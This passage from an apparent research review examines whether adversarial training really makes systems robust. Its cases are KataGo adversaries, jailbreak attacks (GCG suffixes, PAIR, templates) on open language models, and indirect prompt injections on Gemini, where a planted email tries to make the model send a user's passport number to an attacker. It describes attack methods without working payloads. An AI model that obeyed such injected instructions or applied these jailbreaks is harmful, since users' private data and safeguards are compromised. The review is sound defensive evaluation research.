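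Tseng and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned adversary for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, after which it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This comparison is cleaner than the 2023 one because the two KataGo networks have the same architecture and all three win rates use the same amount of search. The frozen adversary's win rate fell by 62 percentage points, while the re-optimized adversary's rose by 10.

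KataGo had not necessarily become easier to attack, because the December network was evidently more vulnerable than the older adversary's results had suggested. The newer adversary won 35% of games against that network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the older adversary, which had trained on it. A Go expert on the team imitated the newer strategy by hand and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Winning with the older strategy had taken more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues guess that the older adversary had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

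### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training used a few hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, in which KataGo and its adversary took turns training. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once its win rate levelled off, they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. The table gives the cost of each round in GPU-days, with the most visits that the victim used while the adversary trained:

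| Round | Victim's training | Adversary's training | Most visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Over the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much computation as defence. Learning to resist a known adversary takes little computation, so a low score for that adversary is weak evidence of how much the victim has improved in general.

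Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim at several levels of search. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. With 4 visits, even the later victims remained vulnerable. Adversaries usually beat victims from earlier rounds. A developer who tested victim 9 only with the adversaries from rounds 1 to 8 would have found it largely robust, but adversary 9 won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

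The victims probably resisted old adversaries partly because they learned from a set of recent games large enough to include games from every earlier round. The adversaries' sets were smaller and dropped all games from the previous round, but the adversaries could still beat the earlier victims. On KataGo's main training run, by contrast, fine-tuning the adversary made it much less successful against the 2022 network.

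### Adversaries that got stuck

Each victim's results against its own adversary are also misleading. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. On a graph of re-optimized win rates by round, those three victims would look robust, and that robustness would seem to disappear by round 9.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that victims 5, 6 and 8 were any more robust than victim 9. Adversary 9 beat every victim, even at 4,096 visits, so there were attacks on those three that their own adversaries had not found. Their adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked. A transferred attack also revealed a failed search for the adversarially trained Inception v3 classifier.

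Unequal training explains only some of the pattern. Adversaries 6 and 8 trained for about 300 GPU-days each, less than a third of adversary 9's total. But adversary 5 had 862 GPU-days, and Tseng and colleagues stopped training it because progress was slow. They acknowledge that victims 5, 6 and 8 might have taken longer to break even if they were no less vulnerable in principle. Adversary 9's wins are therefore evidence about V, the worst-case vulnerability from the first section, but don't show whether an attacker would have needed a larger budget.

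A developer could have caught the problem by checking each victim's results against all the adversaries, as the protocol in a later section requires. Testing each victim against only earlier adversaries would not have been enough, because the adversary that exposed victims 5, 6 and 8 came from round 9.

### Fresh adversaries against the final victim

Adversary 9 had inherited training from eight previous rounds, which a real attacker might be unable to repeat. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against victim 9 without using victims 1 to 8. One, the atari adversary, started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, taken after 164 GPU-days, when it could first beat KataGo at one visit. The other, the stall adversary, started from the finished original.

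| Adversary | Share of victim 9's training computation | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | just under 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Adversary 9 | 26% | | 59% |

These shares make the attacks' compute look very small, partly because victim 9's total includes the 21,681 GPU-days that KataGo had already used before the defence began. The defence itself, including the compute for the adversaries it trained against, added about 6,600 GPU-days. The atari adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, roughly a fifth of that, so the attack still took much less compute than the defence.

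All the adversaries searched with 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512, but the extra search does not explain their success. The stall adversary won as often with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari adversary still won 13% of its games with no search.

At low search, victim 9 seems no harder to exploit than the original network. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the 2022 network. At high search, both fresh adversaries mostly failed, and their progress levelled off.

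Tseng and colleagues do not take the plateau as proof of robustness. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Adversary 9 had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, yet it won against an opponent using 65,536. An evaluator who stopped after the two fresh adversaries would have wrongly concluded that victim 9 was safe at 4,096 visits.

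### Warm starts and early starts

The starting point for training affected which exploit the adversary found. Against the December 2023 network, the warm start from a trained cyclic adversary produced another cyclic attack. When Tseng and colleagues started from the early version instead, the adversary learned a different exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This "gift" adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits.

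For the December network, the warm start produced the attack that held up better under search, but the early start exposed a weakness that the warm start had missed, so running only one of them would have given an incomplete assessment of its weaknesses.

Results against victim 9 were less clear. The early start led to an unusually complicated cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues had expected the stall adversary's warm start to do better at high search than the atari adversary's early start, but both failed. An adversary's starting point, its sequence of opponents and chance could all affect the outcome, and there were too few runs to separate their effects.

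Other starting points did worse. Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the 2022 network itself, but its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Wang and colleagues got a higher win rate against the May 2023 network by continuing an adversary's training from an earlier KataGo checkpoint than by restarting the fine-tuning with that network alone. Intermediate checkpoints may therefore be useful as training opponents as well as test targets.

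The gift adversary also shows that testing an attack on earlier networks can miss a weakness they already had. It won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits, but Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions from its games. The adversary had probably become too specialized in steering the December network into those positions.

### How much the defences achieved

Both defences made KataGo harder to beat at high search. The highest win rates that Tseng and colleagues list for an adversary against each network are:

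| Network | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2024 network | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Victim 9 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The undefended network lost more often with ten million visits than either defended network did with 65,536, about 150 times less search. Some attacks also became less varied. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that the network's training had stopped other versions of the attack from working.

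*Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's online summary of the work, reports that the new attacks took more training computation than attacks on undefended KataGo. This seems fair at high search, where adversary 9 had trained for 7,337 GPU-days, but is less clear at low search, given how quickly the atari adversary succeeded. The measured computation is also only an upper limit on what an attack needs, since a better training method might find a winning adversary with less.

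The intensive defence slightly reduced ordinary playing strength. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against victim 9 when both used 4,096 visits, compared with adversary 9's 59%. A win rate above one half therefore does not by itself show that an opponent has found a flaw. Adversary 9's wins are evidence of a flaw because it used a much smaller network, 600 visits and a strange strategy that human players could easily counter.

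### A fixed adversary throughout training

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new Go program from scratch, using a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. Wu had suggested that the cyclic weakness might arise because convolutional networks build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. The new program lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the new architecture had not removed the weakness.

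Both adversaries were then tested on checkpoints from across KataGo's training. Vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of declining. It dropped when training switched to a larger network with random initial weights, then quickly rose again. KataGo became more vulnerable to these attacks as it became stronger at ordinary Go.

The retrained adversary learned its attack against the finished program, so its lower success on early checkpoints may partly reflect a poor fit to those checkpoints. That explanation is weaker for the original adversary, which had never trained on any checkpoint of this program. But it had trained mostly on strong opponents, and the attack works only if the victim builds the ring. Retraining an adversary on the early checkpoints would show whether they were really safer.

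In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks because doing so would have required extra work on their software. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites adversarial policies as a way to exploit KataGo, but its experiments concern set Go problems. The win rates against the smaller networks do not establish how the larger ones would fare, even if the old adversaries now lose every game.

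## Open language models attacked afresh at each training stage

Anyone can run new attacks against a language model whose weights are public, and some developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. Attacking a small language model also takes far less computation than training a Go adversary. Researchers have therefore rerun attacks on many of these checkpoints. Fresh attacks became much less successful over some training runs and more successful over others, and in one case the direction of the change depended on the attack.

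### Three kinds of automated attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Tokens can't change gradually, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It tries a sample of them on the model and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, usually one of agreement. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient.

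PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model as the attacker. After each failed attempt, the attacker model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request, so PAIR doesn't need access to the target's weights. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that PAIR found jailbreaks in several dozen queries, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more.

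Template attacks either encode the request or wrap it in prewritten text, such as a role-play scenario. The templates stay the same for every model, so they form a frozen suite, whereas GCG and PAIR run a new search on each checkpoint.

### Training models not to say "purple"

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) chose the safety rule that a model must never output the word "purple", which is simple enough to leave no dispute about whether an attack succeeded. They took three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each and trained them on pairs of answers in which only one answer contained the word. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

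The trained models avoided "purple" on all 285 test questions. But GCG suffixes that Kim and colleagues optimized on these models made them produce the word at least 96.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then continued training with some of these suffixes attached to half of the questions. They tested the result with suffixes that they had optimized on the earlier checkpoints but kept out of training, and with new suffixes optimized on the adversarially trained models:

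| Model | Success of old suffixes | Success of new suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 0% | 91.3% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 92.3% |

Judged by the old suffixes, the training had removed the weakness completely. Almost all of that apparent gain was transfer decay.

Finding the new suffixes took more than rerunning GCG with its original settings. The table gives the suffix length and number of steps that worked on each checkpoint:

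| Model | Original | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, no chat template |

These settings give only a rough idea of how much computation the attacks need, because Kim and colleagues looked for settings that worked easily, not those that needed the least computation. The step counts after DPO are averages over 30 suffixes, while the others are for the single best suffix. This difference may be why Vicuna appears to have become easier to attack after adversarial training.

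An evaluator who had kept to 20-token suffixes and 100 steps would probably have found the later Llama-IT checkpoints robust. That finding might have been partly correct, because those checkpoints may have had few working suffixes of that length. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom and so changes the threat model. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from a harder search and how much from fewer successful attacks.

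On Llama-2-chat, the search's starting point mattered too. After DPO, the search began from a phrase that Kim and colleagues had found by hand. After adversarial training, even hand-written starting phrases produced only odd capitalizations of "purple", which did not count. The attack worked only when Kim and colleagues removed the chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't do that, so the 92.3% applies to an attacker who controls the software that runs the model.

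Warm starts helped in a related test. When Kim and colleagues put four example refusals before each question to Vicuna, the old suffixes stopped working entirely. They then ran GCG with the examples in place, starting from an old suffix, and the resulting suffix succeeded 93.3% of the time.

Adversarial training also made the models worse at avoiding the word "violet" when Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French. The share of questions on which Vicuna used the word rose from 0.4% to 75.4%. It rose from 1.8% to 31.9% for Llama-IT and from 1.4% to 26.7% for Llama-2-chat. The questions contained no optimized text, so rerunning GCG would not have revealed the change.

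### A model trained against GCG

*HarmBench* (2024) is a collection of harmful requests and automated attacks for comparing language models. Its developers also trained a model, R2D2, to resist GCG. Optimizing one suffix from scratch took about 20 minutes, too slow for training, so they used warm starts, much as Zheng and colleagues had done with image classifiers. At each of 500 training steps, they took eight attacks from a pool of 180, ran GCG on them for five more steps against the current weights, and trained the model to refuse them. Every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

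Fresh GCG attacks on the finished R2D2 model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2 no matter how long it ran in the test. This could mean that few effective suffixes existed or that the search failed to find them.

Other attacks did much better. PAIR succeeded 48% of the time, and TAP, a version of PAIR that explores several rewrites in parallel, succeeded 61% of the time. *HarmBench* acknowledges that R2D2's gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG and suggests training against several kinds of attack.

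In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) first attacked R2D2 with their usual method, a hand-written prompt combined with a suffix found by random search. This succeeded on only 12% of the 50 test requests, compared with 100% against several Llama models. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt containing an example for the model to imitate. That prompt alone succeeded on 90% of requests, and adding random search raised this to 100%.

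The rise from 12% to 100% is strong evidence because the requests and the judge stayed the same. The HarmBench figures for PAIR and TAP come from different requests and a different judge, so they are less comparable. The prompt with an example worked less well on Llama 2 than on R2D2, so an evaluator who used either prompt alone would have misjudged one of the models.

R2D2 looked robust under a rerun of its training attack, as did the classifiers that collapsed during single-step adversarial training. But the cause may differ, because few suffixes may really have worked against R2D2, and it may have been vulnerable to other kinds of prompt instead.

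Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured how much the starting point of a search can affect its success rate. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, random search succeeded on 50% of requests when each search began from a standard suffix, and on 100% when it began from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Starting from such a suffix did not help against R2D2.

### Gains that survive fresh attacks

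In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues provide better evidence that training can make a language model harder to attack. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or choosing the more harmless of two replies. Their main models were Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label, so they needed no automatic judge.

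In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples with GCG, using the current model, and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, and saved a checkpoint. After the first few rounds, they favoured attacks that were recent or still caused a high loss. They also made the attack stronger as training went on. In round r of R, GCG ran for

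k = 8 + (r/R) × (64 − 8)

steps, which gives 36 steps halfway through and 64 at the end. With a fixed number of steps, the attack would almost never have succeeded in later rounds, leaving the model little to learn from.

Howe and colleagues ran new attacks on the saved checkpoints using 128 steps of GCG, twice the largest number used in training. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. As the classifiers became more robust, their accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

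This fall can't be transfer decay, because every test attack was new. It could still reflect a failing search. Howe and colleagues also tried BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix one token at a time from the most promising candidates, without using gradients. If training had only made the gradients misleading, BEAST should have kept working, but its success rate also fell at every model size. This test is limited because BEAST was the weaker attack to begin with.

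The training helped less when GCG inserted its tokens elsewhere in the text. With the tokens 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their gains, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the tokens at the beginning, no model size reliably benefited. Howe and colleagues ran this last test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute, but it suggests that the improvement applied mainly to attacks near the end of the text. Under a threat model where attackers can insert tokens anywhere, the worst-case vulnerability V may have fallen very little.

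Success also depended smoothly on how much computation the attacker spent. Howe and colleagues fitted the relation

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(c) + b

where p is the success rate, c is the attacker's computation, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. When p is small, it is roughly proportional to c raised to the power a. With a = 0.5, for instance, an attacker who spends four times as much would raise success from 1% to about 2%.

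Adversarial training made attacks with the same compute less effective. For one set of Pythia spam classifiers, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, an attack with the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time.

An attacker could nevertheless keep up by using more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as adversarial training continued. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. Larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation used to defend them, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

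The main limitation is that Howe and colleagues put only classifiers through the rounds of adversarial training. They also attacked some chat models, but did not adversarially train them. The gains may be harder to achieve in chat models, which can comply with a harmful request in many different ways, whereas a classifier has only a few possible answers.

### Four stages of Tulu 3

Most post-training aims to make a model both useful and safe, and any stage of it can change how easily attacks succeed. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open training process and provides a checkpoint for each stage. The process starts with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program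 verifies as correct, such as solutions to math problems.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack afresh on all four checkpoints. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and repeated each test with ten random seeds. On each request, an attack had at most ten steps and stopped at its first success.

They also measured what the attacks cost. Let risk(λ) be the share of requests broken within λ steps, and cost(λ) the average computation spent per request by then. The risk-compute curve plots risk(λ) against cost(λ) as λ increases. The computation needed for 50% success is the lowest cost at which the curve reaches one half:

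C@0.5 = the smallest cost(λ) for which risk(λ) ≥ 0.5

Suppose an attack on four requests uses 10 units of computation per step on each request. It breaks one request at step 1, another at step 2 and a third at step 4, but never breaks the fourth. After two steps, the risk is 50% and the attack has spent 10 units on one request and 20 on each of the others, so C@0.5 is 70/4 = 17.5 units. If an attack does not reach 50% risk within ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues record C@0.5 as infinite.

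The table gives success after ten steps, with C@0.5 in brackets in trillions of arithmetic operations:

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| SFT | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

All three attacks did worse against the SFT checkpoint than against either later one. The margins of error are at most 3 points, so the rise from SFT to DPO is clear. Only the template attack improved much from DPO to RLVR, and the difference for GCG could be due to chance. A second benchmark, JailbreakBench, gave almost the same figures, although it shares some requests with HarmBench.

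The success rate of GCG attacks optimized anew against each checkpoint rose by 23 percentage points between SFT and RLVR. A suite containing only the GCG suffixes that worked on the SFT checkpoint could not have shown this rise, because every suffix in it had already succeeded at SFT.

The figures don't show how much of the change came from weaker resistance to attacks. In the PAIR and template examples that Ehghaghi and colleagues print, the first step sends the plain request, so a model that complies with it would count as broken. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding items that their models got wrong before any attack. Lu and colleagues found that preference optimization made another model refuse fewer harmful requests, so some of the rise for Tulu 3 may have the same cause.

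Automatic judging adds some uncertainty, especially for PAIR, because the judge received the attacker's latest rewrite and the reply but not the original request. In the paper's example, the original request concerned pirated downloads, but the tenth rewrite asked how to share open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as a success. Errors like this could inflate PAIR's success rate, perhaps by different amounts at different stages. GCG keeps the original request in the prompt, so the rise in its success rate after SFT is harder to explain this way.

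Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained too few adversarial prompts and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards did little to reinforce refusals, but they tested neither explanation. Preference training does not always have this effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tests models with different post-training on fixed attack prompts, with no fresh attacks for each model. On Gemma-2-9B, rewritten requests succeeded about 50–60% of the time after SFT but never after ORPO, another method that learns from preferences. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts, so zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 5%.

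### When different attacks disagree

The attacks gave consistent results for Tulu 3 but conflicting results for a model trained specifically for safety. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers produced that model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, by training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. They tested it on 2,000 other harmful prompts from the same dataset. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, an automatic judge rated 47.5% of the original model's answers as safe, compared with 86.5% for the version whose reward also covered helpfulness.

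Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both models with the same three methods as before:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

Depending on the attack, an evaluator could report that the training had made the model much safer, much less safe or almost no different. Even with PAIR, the original model was more robust at low computation, and SafeRL became more robust only when the attack ran longer.

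Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training data, which consisted of natural-language prompts unlike GCG suffixes. That would explain why the training failed to protect against GCG, but not why GCG became more successful. The original model's GCG score may have been low largely because the search needed more than ten steps.

PAIR broke 98% of requests on the original model, so if the judge was right, V was at least 98% before the safety training, for a threat model that allows any prompt. For SafeRL, the best single attack gives a lower bound of 83%. Counting a request as broken if any of the three attacks succeeded would give a tighter bound, perhaps close to 100%. The rise in GCG success therefore shows that an attacker limited to short GCG searches would have found SafeRL easier to break, but it does not show that V increased.

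The averages also hide differences between kinds of harm. Under the template attack, C@0.5 for SafeRL was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime. For three kinds of harm, the attack gained more success per unit of computation on SafeRL than on the original model. The paper's text and figure caption both include cybercrime and illegal activities, but the third kind is chemical and biological weapons in the text and misinformation in the caption.

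### What ten steps can measure

Ten steps is a very small budget for GCG. The attack changes one token per step, so ten steps can replace at most half of the 20-token suffix that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as typical, and the successful searches in the purple experiments took between 50 and 2,300. A score of 31% after ten steps is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the SFT checkpoint is to a longer attack.

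The small budget also limits what one can conclude about V. The strongest attack on each Tulu 3 checkpoint succeeded on 50% of requests after SFT and 90% after RLVR. If the judge was right, V was therefore between 50% and 100% after SFT and between 90% and 100% after RLVR, so the change could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 50. There is stronger evidence that attacks took less effort after RLVR, because C@0.5 for the template attack was half its value after SFT.

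Longer searches would take much more computing time but would be feasible for a few checkpoints. Ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, depending on the model. At that rate, 500 steps would take 150 to 500 hours for each model and random seed, or less if many searches succeeded early.

Each attack gets ten steps, but a GCG step takes more computation than a PAIR step. GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes per step, while PAIR needs one rewrite, one reply and one verdict from the judge. Against the RLVR checkpoint, PAIR reached 50% success with about a seventh of the computation that GCG needed. With equal computation, the gap between their success rates would probably be wider than the table shows. GCG also requires the model's weights, so computation is not an attacker's only constraint.

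Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested GCG suffixes optimized on a different model against Qwen3-8B, and 15% of the attacks succeeded. The paper's description of the models says the suffixes came from the Tulu 3 DPO checkpoint, but its results and figures say Qwen2.5-0.5B, which seems more likely to be correct. GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against Qwen2.5-0.5B and 52% against the Tulu 3 checkpoint, so the transferred suffixes kept 15% of their original success rate if they came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, or 29% if they came from Tulu 3. The paper gives no result for GCG run directly on Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from poor transfer and how much from Qwen3-8B being harder to attack.

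## Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 under old and new attacks

Google does not publish the weights of its Gemini language models, so outsiders cannot rerun attacks such as GCG on them as they can on Tulu 3. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, attacks successive versions itself. In May 2025 it published results for saved and fresh attacks on Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The saved attacks lost most of their effect on the newer model. The strongest fresh attack still succeeded more than half the time in one scenario and nearly always in another.

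### Stealing data through an email

The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model retrieves while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious text.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concentrates on data theft. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a scenario in which Gemini can summarize the user's latest emails and send emails for the user, and the conversation already contains something private, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email containing malicious instructions, and the user asks for a summary. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the passport number to the attacker, and fails if Gemini just summarizes the email. A second scenario uses calendar tools.

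Gemini itself wrote the test conversations, with invented private details. The attacker cannot see the conversation, so a planted prompt has to work whatever the user has said. The researchers therefore scored the finished prompts on conversations that they had held out from the search. In the email scenario, the score is the share of 500 held-out conversations in which the best prompt stole the data:

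Uₜ = max over a of (1/N) Σᵢ sₜ(a, i)

Here a ranges over the prompts that the attack produced, and sₜ(a, i) is 1 if prompt a works in conversation i on checkpoint t. The worst-case vulnerability V from the first section uses the best prompt for each conversation, so U cannot exceed it. For example, if one prompt works only in conversations 1 to 250 and another only in conversations 251 to 500, each scores 50%, so U is 50% but V is 100%. U applies to an attacker who must choose one email in advance, and an attacker who can send several might do better.

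Picking the best prompt by its held-out score inflates U, much as picking a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. The inflation is probably small, because with 500 conversations the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 2 points.

### Training on attacks found against earlier models

Gemini 2.5 was the first generation to receive adversarial training against indirect prompt injection. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), an automated attacker generated effective injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios. The developers then fine-tuned Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request.

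The attacks in the training data came from searches against earlier models, whereas Mądry and colleagues recomputed the attack on the current weights for every batch. Nasr and colleagues argue that this difference matters because training on attacks computed in advance has repeatedly failed to generalize. They say that only training that optimizes attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used in training.

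Prompts optimized against Gemini 2.0 were produced in a similar way to the training data for Gemini 2.5, so the newer model should do particularly well on them, even if no prompt appears in both. This limits how much a frozen suite can reveal.

### The frozen and fresh results

The researchers optimized 1,799 prompts against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on both generations. They also ran fresh attacks on each generation in the email and calendar scenarios. The table gives the success rates of the frozen prompts and of the strongest fresh attack in each scenario:

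| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts optimized on Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% | 74 |
| Strongest fresh attack, email | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Strongest fresh attack, calendar | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |

The last row suggests that the training removed almost none of the problem in the calendar scenario, though a developer who had only the first row might conclude that it had removed four-fifths.

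Subtracting the fall under fresh attacks from the fall under frozen ones gives 28 points using the email scenario and 69 using the calendar scenario. Neither figure is a sound estimate of transfer decay, because the frozen prompts covered different tools and different private data from the fresh tests, so some of the gap could come from the tasks. A matched comparison would replay the best prompts found against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, in the same scenario and on the same held-out conversations as the fresh attack.

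The fresh results still limit how much V can have changed. In the calendar scenario, V was 100% on Gemini 2.0 and at least 94.6% on Gemini 2.5, so it fell by at most 5.4 points on those test conversations. In the email scenario, V was at least 99.8% before and at least 53.6% after, so it could have fallen by as much as 46.4 points or risen by as much as 0.2. The email result is good evidence that these attacks worked less well on the newer model, but it is not known whether a better attack would have closed the gap.

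### A 47% reduction

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a 47% reduction in attack success from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. Its table gives six rates for each model, covering three attacks in each of the two scenarios. These average 89.4% for Gemini 2.0 and 42.1% for Gemini 2.5, so the reduction is about 47 percentage points, or 53% of the original rate.

The average success rate over attacks is the chance of success for someone who picks an attack at random, but a real attacker can try all three and keep the best. Adding a fourth attack that never works on either model would lower both averages without making anyone safer. It would also shrink the reduction in percentage points between the models, because the new attack contributes a change of zero.

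The average can even fall while the strongest attack improves, as the email results in *Gemini 2.5* show. That report covers three generations of the smaller Flash models and two of the larger Pro models. It prints the rates for the newer models and the changes from Gemini 1.5, from which one can work out the older rates:

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
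| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Average | 87.6% | 77.9% | 32.9% | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| Highest | 96.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

(The 98.4% for TAP on 2.0 Flash differs slightly from the 99.8% published in May.)

Actor Critic uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, guided by an estimate of how likely the target is to carry out the attack. Beam Search uses the same kind of estimate to choose random tokens to add to a plain request. TAP, a tree-based variant of PAIR from the previous section, uses only the target's text output.

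Between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, the average attack success rate fell by almost 10 points, but the highest rate rose by 2. A developer tracking the average would have reported progress, while an attacker who could choose the most successful attack would have done slightly better. Between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, both rates fell a lot.

Oddly, Beam Search almost never worked on 2.5 Flash (4.2%) but was the strongest of the three attacks on 2.5 Pro. An evaluator using only Beam Search would rate Flash much safer than Pro, while one using only TAP would rank them the other way around. One possible explanation is that the probability of success on Flash was so close to zero that adding tokens hardly changed it, which gave the search little to guide it. If so, the 4.2% reflects the limits of Beam Search more than the robustness of Flash.

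Attack success also depends on whether the model can do what the attacker wants. TAP succeeded 64.8% of the time on 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, compared with 98.4% on 2.0 Flash. The developers attribute this to Flash-Lite's weaker abilities rather than better resistance. The same could happen over a training run, since an early checkpoint that often fails at tool calls would also fail to carry out the theft. An evaluator could check for this by measuring how often each checkpoint completes the same action when the user asks for it.

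Gemini 2.5's improvement is more impressive because the newer models are better at using tools and still complied with attacks less often. The developers credit the adversarial training, which is plausible, but the two generations differ in many other ways, and a comparison between finished releases cannot isolate the training's effect.

### Eight defences on an unchanged model

The researchers also tested eight defences that do not require retraining the model. Some change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks the retrieved text so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Others inspect the input or output. These include a classifier that checks retrieved data for injections and a perplexity filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. All the tests used Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario, with passport numbers as the private data.

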